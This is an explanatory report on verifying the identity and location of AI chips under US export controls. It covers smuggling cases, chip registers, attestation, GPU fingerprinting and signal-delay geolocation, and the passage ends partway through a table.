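# Verifying the location and identity of AI chips by inspection, without a search warrant

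## AI chips, diversion, and two kinds of official check

AI chip verification means confirming that an AI chip is the one its owner declared and that it is where the owner says it is. An AI chip, also called an AI accelerator, is a processor built to train or run large AI models, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). Governments care where these chips are because computing power limits what an AI developer can do, and because the United States does not allow companies to send the most advanced chips to China and some other countries without a licence. To enforce this rule, officials have to find out where chips went after they were sold. They can send a chip a message over a network and study the reply, or inspect it in person. In the United States, either method raises the question of whether officials must first get a warrant from a judge.

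### Why officials can count chips

A single AI chip does little on its own. Manufacturers mount several of them, commonly eight, in a server, which is a computer in a metal case with its own memory and network ports. Technicians stack servers in racks, and a data centre houses rows of racks with their power supply and cooling. The largest sites hold tens of thousands of AI chips or more. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022.

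AI chips are easier to track than trained AI models. A model is a file, and anyone who has it can copy it in minutes at almost no cost, so a count of copies means very little. A chip can be in only one place at a time, very few factories can make the advanced ones, a single chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars, and a large installation draws enough electricity for a power company to notice.

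Chips and servers also carry identifiers. A server has a serial number on a printed label, and many recent AI chips hold a secret cryptographic key in the hardware, which lets a distant computer confirm which chip is replying. The key is harder to move than the label, and this difference matters a good deal in the smuggling cases. Transformer's 2025 article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, who found in Nvidia's documentation that the company already embeds such keys in its processors.

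### What the export controls forbid

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which it has used since 2022 to restrict China's access to advanced chips. The licence requirement can still apply after a chip leaves the United States, both to shipments between two foreign countries and to transfers within one. The law firm A&O Shearman explains in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) that, until November 2026, the controls generally covered shipments to China, Hong Kong and Macau and to companies headquartered there. Those companies could still rent time on the same chips in a data centre elsewhere, such as in Malaysia.

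A new rule closed part of that gap on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send covered chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold equals about 750 H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats. The rule also requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exception for qualifying buyers with US headquarters.

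### How diversion works

Diversion means moving a chip to a place or user that its export licence or the law does not allow. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told the publication Transformer that a shell company or distributor in a third country usually imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them on to China, after which the shell company disappears. A consignment may be a handful of chips or as many as 10,000. The first leg is lawful or appears to be, so an officer at an American port has little to detect, and any useful check has to come after delivery.

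In the best-documented case, US prosecutors in March 2026 charged three people with ties to the server maker Super Micro Computer: a co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw; a sales manager in Taiwan, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang; and a contractor, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that the conspirators had servers repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. At least $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, according to the indictment as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*.

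In December 2025 a Commerce Department officer came to inspect servers that were supposedly in storage. Prosecutors say that the real servers were already in China by then, and that Sun and another broker had filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working "dummy" servers. The two had allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, which they then moved to the dummies. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing it. If the account is right, an officer who compared the stickers with a list could have found that every serial number matched.

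Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea establishes his guilt on those counts, but not the accuracy of every sum in the indictment or the guilt of the other two men. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026), and Chang is a fugitive. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro.

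The case of Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, is much less settled. The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department published a joint timeline in November. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out an end-use check at the company, which is a visit to see whether goods are with the declared user and being used as declared. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

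That timeline contains no charges. BIS did add Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, its list of foreign parties that need a licence for any item under the regulations. It will presume against granting those licences. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion, but Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the rule contains no claim that diversion took place. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

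Nvidia had tried to check for itself. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that servers often sat in boxes at data centres for weeks or months before anyone set them up, and that Nvidia came to suspect Megaspeed did not want it to look in all of them. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia's top lawyer then stopped sales. A chip in a boxed server has no power and cannot reply to a remote check, so until the server is set up, somebody has to open the box to check it.

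### How much diversion there is

C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit research group that traces illicit trade, looked for restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company filings. It mapped three routes by which such chips probably reach Chinese users:

- Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips came inside much larger contracts, through companies without credentials.
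- Traders sent 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.
- Opaque ownership may hide the real buyer. The example is Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025 and whose ultimate owners may have ties to China. This is a finding about ownership and imports. It does not show that the hardware left for China.

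The purchases and shipments on the first two routes add up to about $15 million, roughly a thirtieth of the $510 million that prosecutors say moved in a few weeks of the Super Micro scheme. C4ADS thinks its figures almost certainly understate the total, because it could count only chips named in the documents, and competent smugglers leave the names out. The university purchases it found average about $30,000 a chip. At that price, $510 million would buy about 17,000 chips, or fewer after accounting for the cost of the rest of the server.

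Other evidence also points to large volumes. A Financial Times investigation, cited by Transformer, found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in three months. The US government has charged seventeen people in six investigations over alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars. In one of these cases, the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* alleges only a plan, in which three defendants sought millions of dollars' worth of chips to ship through Thailand. Adding up the sums in such cases would not give a reliable total, because prosecutions cover only the schemes that investigators found, and the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case is the value of what the Southeast Asian company bought, which may be more than what reached China. It seems safe to say that diversion has run to hundreds of millions of dollars and probably to billions. The share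 of all exported chips that was diverted is much harder to estimate.

In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". At the December 2026 hearing he told senators that he did, regretfully, believe smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips in them (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Nvidia now says that it sold no restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, that the smuggling happens several sales further down the chain, and that it has found no proof against Megaspeed. In his written testimony, Huang also pointed to Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's technology for detecting smuggled chips, and conceded that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (KIOS, 2026) reports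 that Nvidia has begun to require customers to use software that tracks chips. So the company and its critics now agree that somebody should check where the chips are, though they may still disagree about who should do it and how much the checker should see.

### Reading the label and reading the work

Suppose an official visits a data centre, reads a server's serial number, finds it on her list and confirms that the building is at the address the owner gave. She has learned only that the owner's declaration was true. Now suppose she asks the operator to log in and show her which programs are running, which customer is paying for them and what data they use. She may learn trade secrets, or private information about people who have never heard of the data centre.

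The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people and businesses against unreasonable searches. Courts often use the word "search" both for reading a chip's serial number and for examining its computing, particularly when an official has to enter private premises, although in everyday English only the second is a search and the first is an inspection. Calling the serial-number check an inspection therefore does not exempt it from the Constitution. The practical question is whether the official needs a warrant, and US courts allow some regulatory inspections without one.

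Whether checking a chip's identity and location is enough depends on the rule being enforced. If a licence allows a chip to be in Malaysia and the chip is in Shenzhen, those two facts show a breach. Under the remote-access rule of November 2026 they may not be enough, because a chip with the right serial number in its declared rack can still be in breach if the wrong customer is renting it. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that chips installed long ago in a foreign data centre can also come under a new licence requirement if their use changes. BIS expects exporters to keep records of how a data centre checks the ownership of its customers, and does not propose to look inside the machines. This is less intrusive than examining the computing, but the government still learns who the customers are, which it could not learn from a serial number.

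### The stages of a check

Proposals for checking chips differ in detail, but a full check would run in roughly this order:

1. The owner registers the chip. A chip register records each chip's identifier, owner and declared location, and the owner updates it when the chip is sold or moved.
2. The checker identifies the chip, either from its serial number or by attestation, in which the chip returns a reply signed with the secret key in its hardware.
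3. The checker locates the chip. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends it a timed message. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay before the reply limits how far away the chip can be.
4. The checker escalates if something looks wrong. The trigger might be a missing reply, or a delay too long for the declared address.
5. Officials or auditors visit the site and compare the chips they find with the register.
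6. The visitors report what they found to the regulator, which may close the matter, impose a penalty or pass the file to prosecutors.

The Chip Security Act, which has cleared a House committee (Bloomberg Law, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026), would push chipmakers towards the remote stages. According to the official timeline, the Megaspeed investigation did not use them. Commerce relied on its own monitoring and the seller's records, and the site visit came between five and seventeen months after the case opened. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) advises chip sellers and data centres to treat that sequence, from a records request to a site visit to a criminal investigation, as a guide to how later cases may develop. The legal requirements can change along the way, because an official checking regulatory compliance may not need a warrant,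 while one gathering evidence of a crime usually will.

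## Registering chips and proving which chip is answering

An official who finds an AI chip in Kuala Lumpur can tell whether it belongs there only if she knows where its owner declared it to be, which a chip register records. She also needs proof that the chip in front of her, or the one replying over the network, is the one in the register. Either part can fail while the other works. In the Super Micro case, for example, the stickers that smugglers allegedly moved could have matched an accurate register.

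### What an entry holds and how it changes

The most detailed specification is the draft rule in CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. For each chip that changes hands or moves, the draft requires:

- the serial number, meaning the most tamper-resistant identifier that an inspector can find on the device
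- the product name and export classification number
- whether the owner has declared the chip lost
- the name, address and telephone number of the new owner
- the same details for whoever owns or operates the site
- the dates on which the transfer should begin and end

The owner and the site operator need separate fields because many companies keep their chips in somebody else's data centre.

Suppose a company in Singapore sells 200 GPUs to a company in Malaysia on 10 March and ships them to a data centre in Johor. Under the draft, the seller has until 30 April, the last day of the following month, to report the transfer. BIS would then record the buyer as owner and Johor as the site, and would presumably keep the old entry. For up to seven weeks, the register could list 200 chips in the wrong country without anyone having broken the rule.

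The draft does not require the buyer to confirm that the chips arrived. A second report, from the buyer, would expose a consignment that left Singapore but never reached Johor, though a shell company set up for smuggling would falsely confirm delivery. Loans and leases do not count as changes of ownership, so if an owner leases its chips to a new company and leaves them in the same building, neither has to report it.

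Repairs make chips harder to track. The draft counts any move between addresses as a change of location, even a temporary move for testing or a move between two buildings of the same company, so sending a chip out for repair would probably count too. A repair can also put a working chip into a different server, so a register that lists only servers will gradually become less accurate about which chips are inside them. For chips that never come back, an earlier proposal by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), would make owners report when a chip is destroyed or lost.

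### Who could keep the register

A chipmaker already knows which chips it made and who first bought them. CNAS suggests that chip designers keep a running list of chips and buyers, and tell BIS when a notable batch goes missing. But most smuggling seems to happen several sales later, which weakens this approach. In the same paper, CNAS argues that American law gives companies a reason to know as little as possible about who finally owns their chips, since penalties depend partly on whether they broke the rules wilfully or negligently.

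A government can compel reports and punish false ones. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks that the United States and its allies could begin with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. That would cover a large share of the chips, but these are not the companies most likely to smuggle them. Small distributors and new cloud firms would start reporting later, and they would be harder to register.

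If rival states want to check each other, neither is likely to trust a register the other can edit, so an international body is the natural choice to keep it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an international register in which makers, sellers and resellers report transfers to a ledger that auditors can check. The paper leaves open how far to exempt small owners, whose privacy is more at stake than that of a company with 50,000 chips.

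### Three designs compared

The design of a chip register depends on its purpose, as three proposals show. Shavit wants to verify rules on large training runs in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), so inspectors need a complete list of chips from which to draw a sample. Fist and Grunewald want to help BIS detect large-scale smuggling at low cost. A pilot could use some of BIS's existing end-use checks, but they ask Congress to fund the full programme, which would need about 33 staff and roughly $11 million a year. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) considers a treaty between governments that may spend billions of dollars on cheating.

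| | Shavit | Fist and Grunewald | Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeper | International consortium | BIS | Central regulator |
| Chips covered | All advanced AI chips, from the factory onwards | Exported chips under US control | New and existing AI chips in the countries taking part |
| Who reports | Each holder in the chain | Owners, as a licence condition | Owners or data-centre operators |
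| Main check on the entries | Random inspection of chips | Random inspection at short notice, perhaps by post | Visits to sites, possibly with permanent cameras |

Shavit would have the consortium count chips as they leave the production line, which is feasible because fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make the relevant chips in 2023. The consortium would then follow the silicon through cutting and packaging to the first owner. The last holder would be responsible for anything that disappeared on the way. Belfield applies the same rule to finished chips, arguing that this gives every company in the chain a reason to watch its customers.

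A factory count can be used to check the register, since the number of chips listed should equal the number made minus the number destroyed. If the factories have made 3 million chips, owners have reported 100,000 destroyed and the register lists 2.8 million, then 100,000 are missing, even though nobody has reported a loss. A register that begins at export, like the one Fist and Grunewald propose, cannot support this check worldwide, because BIS would learn of a chip only when an exporter applied for a licence. BIS would normally grant the licence in return for the data.

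Their design instead has a quick way to test entries. In the full programme, BIS would draw identifiers at random every two weeks and tell the owners to produce those chips, for example by posting them to a nearby US government office. Staff would compare each chip's identifier with its entry and look for tampering. If an owner sent nothing, or sent a chip that failed inspection, BIS could investigate current and previous owners, visit the site or temporarily bar the owner from buying controlled chips.

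Scher and Thiergart rate a register as highly feasible in under a year, but allow one to three years for chip identities that are harder to fake. Until then, they would rely on physical inspection. That seems right for a treaty, but it requires far more access than an export-control agency needs to find a missing shipment.

### What a register cannot show by itself

All these designs start with self-reporting. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds the same weakness in existing AI rules in the European Union, the United States and Britain, none of which has an independent technical way to verify the computing figures that companies report. If an owner secretly resells a chip, the chip's registry entry does not change. Others discover the resale only when someone asks to see the chip or sends it a challenge that it fails to answer.

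False reports of chip failure are harder to catch. Fist and Grunewald estimate that about 5 per cent of data-centre AI chips fail each year in heavy use. At that rate, the owner of 1,000 chips could report 50 dead every year without looking unusual, and sell some that still worked. Shavit proposes investigating owners who lose many chips at once, but this would miss small, regular losses. Requiring owners to hand in dead chips would partly solve the problem.

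A register would also miss chips sold before it began. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that millions of AI chips already existed and that, to their knowledge, nobody had tracked them centrally. *Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees* are proposed secure processors that would sit beside AI chips and enforce agreed rules. For older chips without them, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a census based on chipmakers' records. According to the paper, coverage should be very high because a small number of multinational companies hold most of the chips in a limited number of large data centres.

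That is plausible for the companies that would fill in the form, but it does not help much with chips that have already been smuggled. CNAS estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The estimate is very uncertain because it comes from a model that extrapolates from press reports. Even the low end, though, is enough for a substantial computing cluster that no census would find.

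A register should work better for future chips. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) considers a developer who tries to hide a large training run by spreading it over many sites. This is less efficient than using one site, so it takes more chips in total. If a register covered most chips, the developer would have to smuggle chips or make them secretly on a large scale, which would be hard.

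### A label, a reported number and a key

People use the phrase "serial number" for things that differ a good deal in how easily someone can fake them.

The printed serial number is on a label or engraved on the hardware. An inspector can read it without switching anything on, which is useful for servers in boxes, but a label can end up on a different machine.

The second identifier is a permanent number that many chips carry in their circuits, which an operator can display by typing a command. Swapping the chip's sticker does not change this number. But the software that reports it runs on the owner's computer, and an owner who controls that software can make it display any number. An inspector can trust the result more if she plugs in her own reader. Scher and Thiergart warn that a determined adversary can defeat basic serial numbers.

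The third identifier is a cryptographic key inside the chip. The chip uses the key only to sign messages and never reveals it, so the owner's software can block or delay a reply but cannot forge one without obtaining the key. This is the only one of the three identifiers suited to checking chips over a network when the owner may be lying. A good register would hold all three identifiers for each chip and link them to the server that contains it. Inspectors could then use a mismatch, such as the right label on the wrong chip, as evidence.

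### How attestation works

Attestation depends on a pair of keys. The private key stays in the chip and makes signatures. Anyone can use the matching public key to check a signature, but not to make one. During manufacture, the maker also signs a certificate, a small digital document which confirms that this public key belongs to a genuine chip. A check then runs as follows:

1. The checker picks a new random number, called a challenge, and sends it to the site.
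2. The chip signs the challenge with its private key and returns the signature with its certificate.
3. The checker tests the signature against the challenge, using the public key in the certificate. If it passes, something that holds the private key has replied since the challenge went out. A recording of last month's reply would fail, because it would carry a signature on a different number.
4. The checker confirms that the maker signed the certificate. Without this step, anyone could generate a pair of keys on a laptop and call it an H100.
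5. The checker looks up the chip in the register and compares the listed owner and site with the place that received the challenge.

The last step works only if the register contains the public key, or if the maker supplies a table linking keys to serial numbers. A register compiled from shipping papers would list only printed numbers, so without that table the checker would have a valid signature but nothing to compare it to.

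A valid reply does not show where the chip is. A computer at the declared site could forward the challenge to a chip in another country and send back the answer, and the signature would still be valid. Attestation also does not show who owns or is renting the chip.

### Which Nvidia chips can do this

Nvidia supports attestation on its Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, and on the later Blackwell chips. The attestation keys belong to a feature called Confidential Computing. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, say that current methods of identifying chips for location checks rely on this feature. But Nvidia built it to let cloud customers confirm that they are using a genuine Nvidia chip with approved low-level software, and to keep their data hidden from the cloud company.

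For the purposes of a register, the two generations provide much the same proof that a genuine Nvidia chip with a particular key took part in the exchange. It is less clear how far the older A100 can do this, so a regulator should assume that an A100 has only a serial number until Nvidia demonstrates otherwise.

Nvidia designed Confidential Computing for cloud customers, who mostly fear software attacks and prying by the cloud company, but a regulator has to worry about a chip's owner, who has physical access to it and plenty of time. Tee and Happel note that Confidential Computing was not designed to withstand advanced physical attacks, which may be able to extract a stored key. A decoy with a copy of that key could answer for a chip that had been moved elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart think that existing chips are probably not secure against the most capable governments, and that better-protected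 ones would take at least two years to develop.

This is less damaging for export controls than for a treaty. Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler with 1,000 chips would have to extract 1,000 keys, and the most advanced methods alleged in the Super Micro case are relabelling and filling a warehouse with dummies. An attack may also leave marks. Shavit argues that a later inspection would almost certainly reveal the damage from most physical attacks, especially if the maker adds tamper-evident packaging. Ansari likewise thinks regulators should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, because tamper-proof hardware is an unrealistic standard. Both arguments assume that somebody eventually inspects the chip.

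### Identifying a chip by its imperfections

Two chips of the same model differ slightly because no factory is perfectly precise. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) showed that a website could use such differences in graphics processors to tell apart devices that otherwise looked identical. The paper described this as a privacy risk, since websites could track people this way without their knowledge. Tee and Happel apply the idea to chip verification, where a fingerprint based on these differences could replace the stored key.

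The program makes the parts of a GPU compete to read a shared counter and add one to it, over and over. The numbers a part reads show when it got its turn, and the pattern of turns varies from chip to chip. A starting number, or seed, determines which thread in each part competes and how long it waits. Like the random challenge in attestation, a new seed prevents the owner from replaying an old answer, because it produces a new fingerprint.

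The maker or regulator would run the program on every chip before sale and record each chip's fingerprints for many secret seeds. Later, the checker would send a chip one of those seeds and compare the resulting fingerprint with the recorded ones. The closest recorded fingerprint identifies the chip. The distance between two fingerprints *x* and *y* is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries, Σ|*xᵢ* − *yᵢ*|.

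Tee and Happel rented 24 H200 chips through a cloud marketplace and ran the program 10 times on each chip with each of 2 seeds, for 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each chip and seed, they treated 8 runs as the record and used the other 2 as tests. A single test run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 97.3 to 99.5), compared with about 4 per cent for guessing. When they took the better match from two test runs, they identified every chip (95 per cent confidence interval 98.5 to 100).

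This is a good result for a first test, but it does not show how well the method would work on a large fleet. The program had to find the closest match among 24 chips, and a register might hold a million. Each added chip is another chance for a wrong chip's fingerprint to match better than the right one. As a rough illustration, suppose each wrong chip has the same small, independent chance of beating the right one. The single-run result then implies a chance of about 0.05 per cent per wrong chip, so accuracy would fall to about 59 per cent with 1,000 chips on record and to under 1 per cent with 10,000. The real decline could be much gentler, because a few noisy runs may have caused most of the errors. Using more runs per chip would also improve accuracy.

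A checker could avoid searching the whole register by testing only whether a chip is the one its owner says it is. She would need a cut-off for how close a match must be. A stricter cut-off would accept fewer substitutes but reject more genuine chips, and the published accuracy figures do not measure either error. If a system wrongly rejected 1 per cent of genuine chips, each check of a data centre with 100,000 of them would produce 1,000 false alarms.

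Tee and Happel list other open problems. Fingerprints might change with temperature or age, or after the chip is restarted or transported. An owner might find a way to run the program faster, or to simulate the chip well enough to answer without it. Speed matters because the checker also wants to use the delay to estimate how far away the chip is. A 1 per cent variation in run time would be 29 milliseconds, long enough in principle for a signal to travel more than 4,000 kilometres and back.

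Registration would also occupy each new chip for about 100 minutes before sale, because weekly checks for five years would use up 260 seeds, with 8 recorded runs per seed. That may be acceptable for a product that costs tens of thousands of dollars, but it would add noticeably to production time. For now, fingerprinting looks more useful as a second test alongside the key than as a replacement for it.

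### A thousand chips and 990 answers

Suppose a register lists 1,000 chips at a site. The checker sends out challenges and receives 990 valid answers, 4 of which carry identifiers registered at other sites. Only 986 answers match the site's own entries, so 14 listed chips have not answered, rather than the 10 found by subtracting 990 from 1,000.

Innocent explanations are easy to find:

- Some chips have failed. At 5 per cent a year, a site this size loses about one chip a week, so 14 would be roughly 15 weeks of failures.
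- One server is switched off. Since servers commonly hold eight chips, this alone could explain more than half of the silence.
- A network fault or outdated software is blocking replies.
- Technicians replaced four failed chips with spares from another site, and nobody updated the register.
- The paperwork is late, or was never due. The CNAS draft would require reports only for transfers of more than 100 chips in three months, so an owner could move four without telling anyone.
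- Somebody entered the wrong site when the chips were first registered.

The guilty explanations fit the same numbers:

- The owner has sold the 14 silent chips and plans to report them as failures.
- The owner brought in four chips from another site to make up the numbers before the check.
- Someone diverted the four chips from their registered owner, and this site bought them, perhaps without knowing.
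- The four chips are not at the site at all, and a computer there is forwarding their answers.
- Someone has copied four keys and is using them in other hardware.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that software automatically flag this kind of mismatch, such as a chip registered to one laboratory that reports from another region. It is harder to tell what caused the mismatch. A careful cheat would try to avoid being flagged by making the missing chips' own keys appear to answer, so four foreign identifiers look more like untidy maintenance than sophisticated cheating.

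The checker can narrow down the explanations from her desk. She can ask which servers held the 14 silent chips. If eight of them shared a server that went for repair last week, the repair company should have a record of it. She can also challenge the four unexpected chips at this site and at their registered sites at the same time. If they answer only here, they have probably moved, and someone should have paperwork for the move. If they seem to answer in both places, either someone has copied the keys or one site is forwarding messages to the other. Forwarding can be innocent, for instance when a company routes the management traffic of two data centres through one gateway.

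The other 986 answers are also somewhat suspect, because they show only that 986 keys work and are connected to a network. The answers would be the same if half of the chips were in another country.

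## Measuring a chip's location from signal delay

Attestation does not show which country a chip is in, but timing the signed reply can narrow that down. A fast reply puts a firm upper limit on the chip's distance, while a slow one is much less informative because a nearby chip can also reply slowly.

Brass and Aarne (2024) set out how measuring signal delay could support export controls in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They point out that confirming a chip is outside a restricted country is much easier than finding a chip that could be anywhere in the world. Export-control officers mostly need only that confirmation.

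### Satellite positions and IP addresses

A phone finds its position by comparing signals from several satellites. An AI chip could in theory do the same and report its location, but it would need an antenna. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) also points out that satellite signals often cannot get through data centre walls. A dishonest owner can also broadcast false signals. Civilian GPS is unencrypted, and Brass and Aarne cite researchers who faked it for about $200. In another demonstration, a team from the University of Texas at Austin steered an $80 million yacht off course without the ship's instruments registering a problem.

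Europe's Galileo satellites can send authenticated signals, which are harder to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned design document that builds on Brass and Aarne's report of the same name, suggests using them at sites close to a restricted country. But the owner would have to install an antenna, and the signal would show the location of the antenna, which a long enough cable or a network link could separate from the chip.

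An IP address, the number that routes data to a device on the internet, is even weaker evidence. The databases that match these addresses to places are sometimes wrong even when nobody is cheating. An owner can also send traffic through a relay, such as a virtual private network, so that a checker sees the relay's address in Malaysia instead of the chip's address in China. Brass and Aarne think evidence of this kind is probably good enough for a company that would lose a lot by being caught, such as a large American technology firm, but they would not rely on it for a shell company. It can still serve as a cross-check, since a checker would have reason to ask questions if the address were in one country and the signal delay fit only another.

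### From a delay to a distance

Delay-based location verification replaces the chip's own report of its position with a measurement that somebody else makes. A single check runs like this:

1. A landmark server sends the chip an attestation challenge and notes the time.
2. The landmark notes when the signed reply arrives and checks the signature.
3. The landmark converts the round-trip time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
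4. Other landmarks repeat the exchange, and the checker looks at where their limits overlap.

Call the distance to the chip *d*, the signal speed *v* and the time the chip spends on the reply *p*. The outward journey takes at least *d*/*v*, and so does the return. The round-trip time is therefore at least 2*d*/*v* + *p*. Since *p* cannot be less than zero:

*d* ≤ *v* × round-trip time / 2

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond (ms) in a vacuum, so the chip can be at most 150 km from the landmark for each millisecond of round-trip time. In glass fibre, light travels about 200 km per millisecond, which lowers the limit to 100 km. The formula holds even if the two journeys take different amounts of time, because neither can take less than *d*/*v*. The chip does not need an accurate clock, because only the landmark measures the time.

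The safe limit treats *p* as zero even though signing always takes some time. If a chip normally needs 2 ms to sign, subtracting 2 ms from every reply would reduce an honest chip's distance limit by 300 km at vacuum speed. But an owner who found a way to sign in 0.5 ms could then use the other 1.5 ms to hide 225 km of extra distance. Treating *p* as zero makes honest chips look somewhat farther away than they are, but it prevents owners from hiding distance by signing faster.

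The timed exchange also has to include the signature. According to the unsigned design, most AI chips cannot run the network protocol themselves, so the server's main processor passes messages to and from them. If a landmark timed only an ordinary ping, an empty message used to measure delay, that processor could answer promptly from Kuala Lumpur while the AI chip signed its messages in Shenzhen. Timing the signed reply would reveal this, because forwarding a challenge from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen and back would add about 17 ms even over a straight link at the speed of light.

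Each landmark's limit draws a circle on the map, and the chip must be inside all of the circles. If a chip's round-trip reply takes 6 ms to Singapore and 12 ms to Bangkok, the chip is within 900 km of Singapore and 1,800 km of Bangkok, even if the signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. The Bangkok circle includes much of southern China and the Singapore circle includes southern Sumatra, but the overlap includes neither. Adding another landmark can shrink the area but never enlarge it, even if the chip's reply to that landmark is slow.

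Researchers at Carleton University designed a related method, Client Presence Verification, for internet users who claim to be in a particular place. Three servers measure the delays between themselves and the user's device to test whether the device is inside the triangle the servers form. The method suits a register well because the register already contains a claimed location to test.

### Kuala Lumpur and Hanoi

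If a chip is licensed for Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from Singapore, and a landmark in Singapore receives its reply after 6 ms, the chip is within 900 km of Singapore, whatever route the signal took. The nearest part of mainland China is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip is outside mainland China. Any reply within about 12 ms would show this too. The round trip over fibre takes at least 3 ms, which leaves an honest operator about 9 ms for detours, queues and signing.

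The reply only places the chip within 900 km of Singapore, an area that includes all of peninsular Malaysia and much of Sumatra. An owner who moved the chip from Kuala Lumpur to Johor without telling anyone would still pass. A 1 ms reply to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur would test the declared address more closely, placing the chip within 150 km of the landmark, but it would not identify the building.

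Now suppose the licence is for Hanoi, which is less than 140 km from the Chinese border. A landmark in Singapore can't rule out China, because Hanoi is about 2,200 km from Singapore, farther than the nearest parts of China, and any circle wide enough to include Hanoi also includes Chinese territory. The landmark has to be in or very near Hanoi, and the reply has to arrive in under 0.9 ms to rule out China even if the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum.

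Two data centres in the same city can exchange a simple message within 0.9 ms. A signed reply is harder, because computing the signature alone may take longer than that. Cryptographers have designed distance-bounding protocols for this problem. The device does the slow calculations before or after the timed exchange and performs only a very quick secret operation during it. Chipmakers would have to build such a protocol into the chip's protected functions. Without one, a chip in Hanoi might reply too slowly to prove its location, even when its owner has done nothing wrong.

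### The Japan and China case study

Brass and Aarne illustrate the method with two imaginary chips and real delay measurements between data centres. A Japanese company buys both chips, keeps one in central Tokyo and resells the other to a restricted Chinese company, which installs it in Shanghai. The nearest landmark is in Osaka.

The average one-way delay between Tokyo and Osaka was 4.665 ms. Light travels 933 km through fibre in that time, so the first chip can be no farther than that from Osaka. Brass and Aarne conclude that it is implausible for the chip to be in China. Part of North Korea is within that range, but they think a chip there would be very unlikely to reach Osaka in under 5 ms because the country's internet connections are poor.

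The one-way delay between Shanghai and Osaka was 24.24 ms, so the second chip could be up to 4,848 km away. A circle with that radius covers most of China as well as Tokyo, so the delay neither confirms that the chip is still in Japan nor shows that it has left. Brass and Aarne would treat this result as a reason to investigate.

The first result holds by a narrow margin. The nearest corner of China, beside the North Korean and Russian borders, is about 960 km from Osaka, and the circle's radius is 933 km. If the checker used the speed of light in a vacuum, the radius would grow to about 1,400 km and the circle would include parts of north-eastern and eastern China. The chip that is actually in Tokyo would then get the same inconclusive result as the diverted one.

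| Landmark and chip | Round-trip time | Limit at vacuum speed | Limit at fibre speed | Does it rule out mainland China? |
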